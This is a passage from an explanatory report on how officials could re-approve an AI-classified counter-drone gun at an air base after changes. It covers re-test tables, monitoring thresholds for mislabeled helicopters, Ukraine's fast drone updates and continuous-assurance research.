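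In the United States, the FAA provides a check on counter-drone weapons from outside the Pentagon. Under an agreement that five departments announced in November 2026, it will assess the safety risks of proposed systems. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that the FAA can recommend ways to reduce the risks and can restrict the airspace if it thinks those measures are inadequate. The departments have not published the agreement. As announced, it gives the FAA no veto over a weapon, but the FAA can restrict airspace, including around an airport, without the Pentagon's permission.

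### A procedure for re-approval

Approval covers the gun as it was on the day it was approved. Richard and colleagues argue that for AI agents the decision to field becomes "a continuing act", because some evidence can only come from service and old evidence goes out of date. They suggest that officials set conditions under which evidence expires and name a person responsible for each condition. The idea also suits the gun's classifier, even though it is fixed. The evidence on helicopters might expire after a year, or as soon as the base receives a new type of helicopter, and the officer who runs the airfield would report its arrival.

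The procedure begins with a record of the approved configuration. For the gun, this covers the classifier's weights (the numbers that training produced), the versions of all other software, the thresholds, the stored maps, the sensors, the ammunition, the rules card and the operators' training. Each software file should have a digital fingerprint, so that the gun can detect an unapproved file and block startup. Under a Pentagon software instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must also record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) adds that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

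Officials then agree in advance which changes require new tests, and what the gun may do until those tests are finished:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the classifier | Helicopter and drone trials; a replay of recorded traffic | The gun keeps the old version |
| The base fits a new camera or radar | Classifier trials, radar accuracy, and a search for faults that defeat both the classifier and the monitor | The operator approves every shot |
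| The gun moves to another region | A survey of local traffic and weather, new maps of blocked directions, a fresh look at the legal conditions | The gun runs unloaded |
| Headquarters changes the rules of engagement | Checks of the logic; a replay; operator trials if the operator's task changes | The operator applies the new rule by hand, or the gun is off |
| The enemy sends larger raids or new types of drone | Red-team attacks and operator trials at the new raid size | The commander reports failures daily and may narrow the sector |

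A new enemy tactic is the easiest change to miss, because nobody on the base has altered the gun. Intelligence officers may learn of the tactic weeks before the programme office does, so one of them needs to be explicitly assigned to report it.

After each change, testers run regression tests, which repeat a standard set of trials to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The set should include a trial for every failure the weapon has had. Testers should also replace some of the trials from time to time and keep a few secret from the engineers.

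The Pentagon's software instruction also requires continuous performance monitoring of AI systems in operation. Engineers need a measure that doesn't depend on counting wrong shots at helicopters, because even one is a disaster. Almost every helicopter answers the interrogator, so they can remove the reply from the recording, run the track through the software again and see whether it classifies the helicopter as a drone. About 83 helicopters pass the gun each month. If the software mislabels one in 50, it will mislabel fewer than two a month on average, and five or more in only about 3 months in 100. If the error rate rose to one in ten, it would mislabel five or more in 93 months in 100. Five mislabeled helicopters in a month is therefore a sensible threshold for stopping automatic fire and investigating.

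Operators should also report near misses, including shots they stopped at the last moment. They will do so only if a report doesn't count against them. Any operator, tower controller or base commander should be able to stop automatic fire at once, but only the approving official should be able to restore it, after reviewing what caused the stop. Returning to an earlier software version is often the quickest remedy, though it may not be safe if the enemy has since learned how to beat that version.

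### Why a new classifier needs trials of its own

Suppose the gun's classifier has made no errors in 299 passes by silent helicopters, which rules out an error rate above 1 per cent. The enemy then starts using drones shaped like light aircraft, and engineers retrain the classifier to recognise them. The new version is better at finding these drones but mislabels one in ten silent helicopters seen nose-on. If a fifth of passes are nose-on, its overall error rate for silent helicopters is 2 per cent.

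If testers had flown the new version 299 times, they would have expected about six failures, with roughly a 1 in 400 chance of seeing none. If the office carries the old record over to the new version, it will report no failures. The 299 passes tested a different set of weights, even if both files have the same name and run on the same computer.

A quick check may not reveal the problem either. The new version would have a 55 per cent chance of completing 30 ordinary passes without a failure. Testers are much more likely to find the fault if they consider what the change could have affected. Light aircraft and helicopters look most alike from the front, so if testers flew all 30 passes nose-on, the chance of missing the fault would fall to 4 per cent.

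If the testers kept the sensor data from the 299 passes, they can run the new classifier on it in an afternoon. This counts as 299 trials of the new version if the recordings contain everything the classifier would have received, and if nobody used them to train the new version or to choose it from among several candidates. The first condition may not hold if the gun's software decides where to point the camera, because the new version might have pointed it somewhere the old one didn't. A few dozen live passes would help to show whether this matters.

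Some of the old evidence still applies, such as the shell trajectories and the proof about the sector limit. The office needs to write down why the change could not have affected each result it keeps. Software that learns in service, whose legal status is already doubtful, would need such an argument for every change it made to itself.

### Ukraine's updates and continuous assurance

Slow re-approval can leave a weapon out of date even when engineers fix it quickly. Suppose the enemy finds a way around the gun every six weeks, and each fix works until the enemy's next change. If engineers need two weeks to field a fix, the gun is up to date two-thirds of the time. If approval extends the total to five weeks, it is up to date one-sixth of the time, and at six weeks or more it never is. A six-week cycle is realistic, since by one account Russia ruined Excalibur's accuracy within that time.

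Ukraine has built its drone forces around short development cycles. Units send feedback straight to manufacturers, who change radios and software, often within weeks, and test the changes at the front. Bondar wrote in 2025 that Ukrainian developers favour small AI models that are trained on small datasets and can be retrained quickly. Under a scheme that began in 2024, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on equipment they choose, so drones that work attract more orders.

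This gives Ukraine much faster feedback than any test range could, but less knowledge of what goes wrong. A video of a destroyed vehicle earns points, but a drone that vanished or followed the wrong car may leave no video at all. Having many versions in use at once also makes it hard to collect enough results on any one of them to estimate an error rate of 1 per cent. Ukraine has strong reasons to accept this, because it is fighting for survival and usually loses little when a drone misses. A rare mistake could do more harm if the weapon were a gun beside a runway used by rescue helicopters.

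Researchers who work on continuous assurance want to update the existing safety case along with the machine. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which software links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Monitors check the assumptions during operation. If an assumption fails, or if the confidence score for a claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, the claim is reopened. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then rebuild the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, starting with those that matter most for safety and taking account of the cost.

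If the gun were given a new classifier, engineers would have to re-examine the claim about silent helicopters but not the claim about the sector. That would save a great deal of work. The paper cites earlier research that found engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and tend to overestimate how much a change affects.

The scheme is far from ready for a weapon. Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design stage, for a scenario in which a robot patrols four fixed points in a nuclear store. Their tool rewrites parts of the safety argument when results from one verification program change, but engineers still link the results of a second program by hand. Physical trials, such as flying a helicopter past the gun in the rain, would remain the slowest part of re-approval. The confidence score also needs a sound basis, or it will only make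 a guess look precise. Continuous assurance therefore sacrifices speed, and maintaining the links may be too much work for a small manufacturer.

The air-base gun could use both approaches for different changes. Engineers might release a new version overnight if it passed the replay and the monitor still blocked automatic fire whenever a helicopter was out. Any change that weakened that block, or let the gun fire closer to crewed aircraft, would need live trials first. Overnight releases depend on accurate tower records, so the base would have to stop them whenever visiting helicopters were operating nearby without telling the tower.
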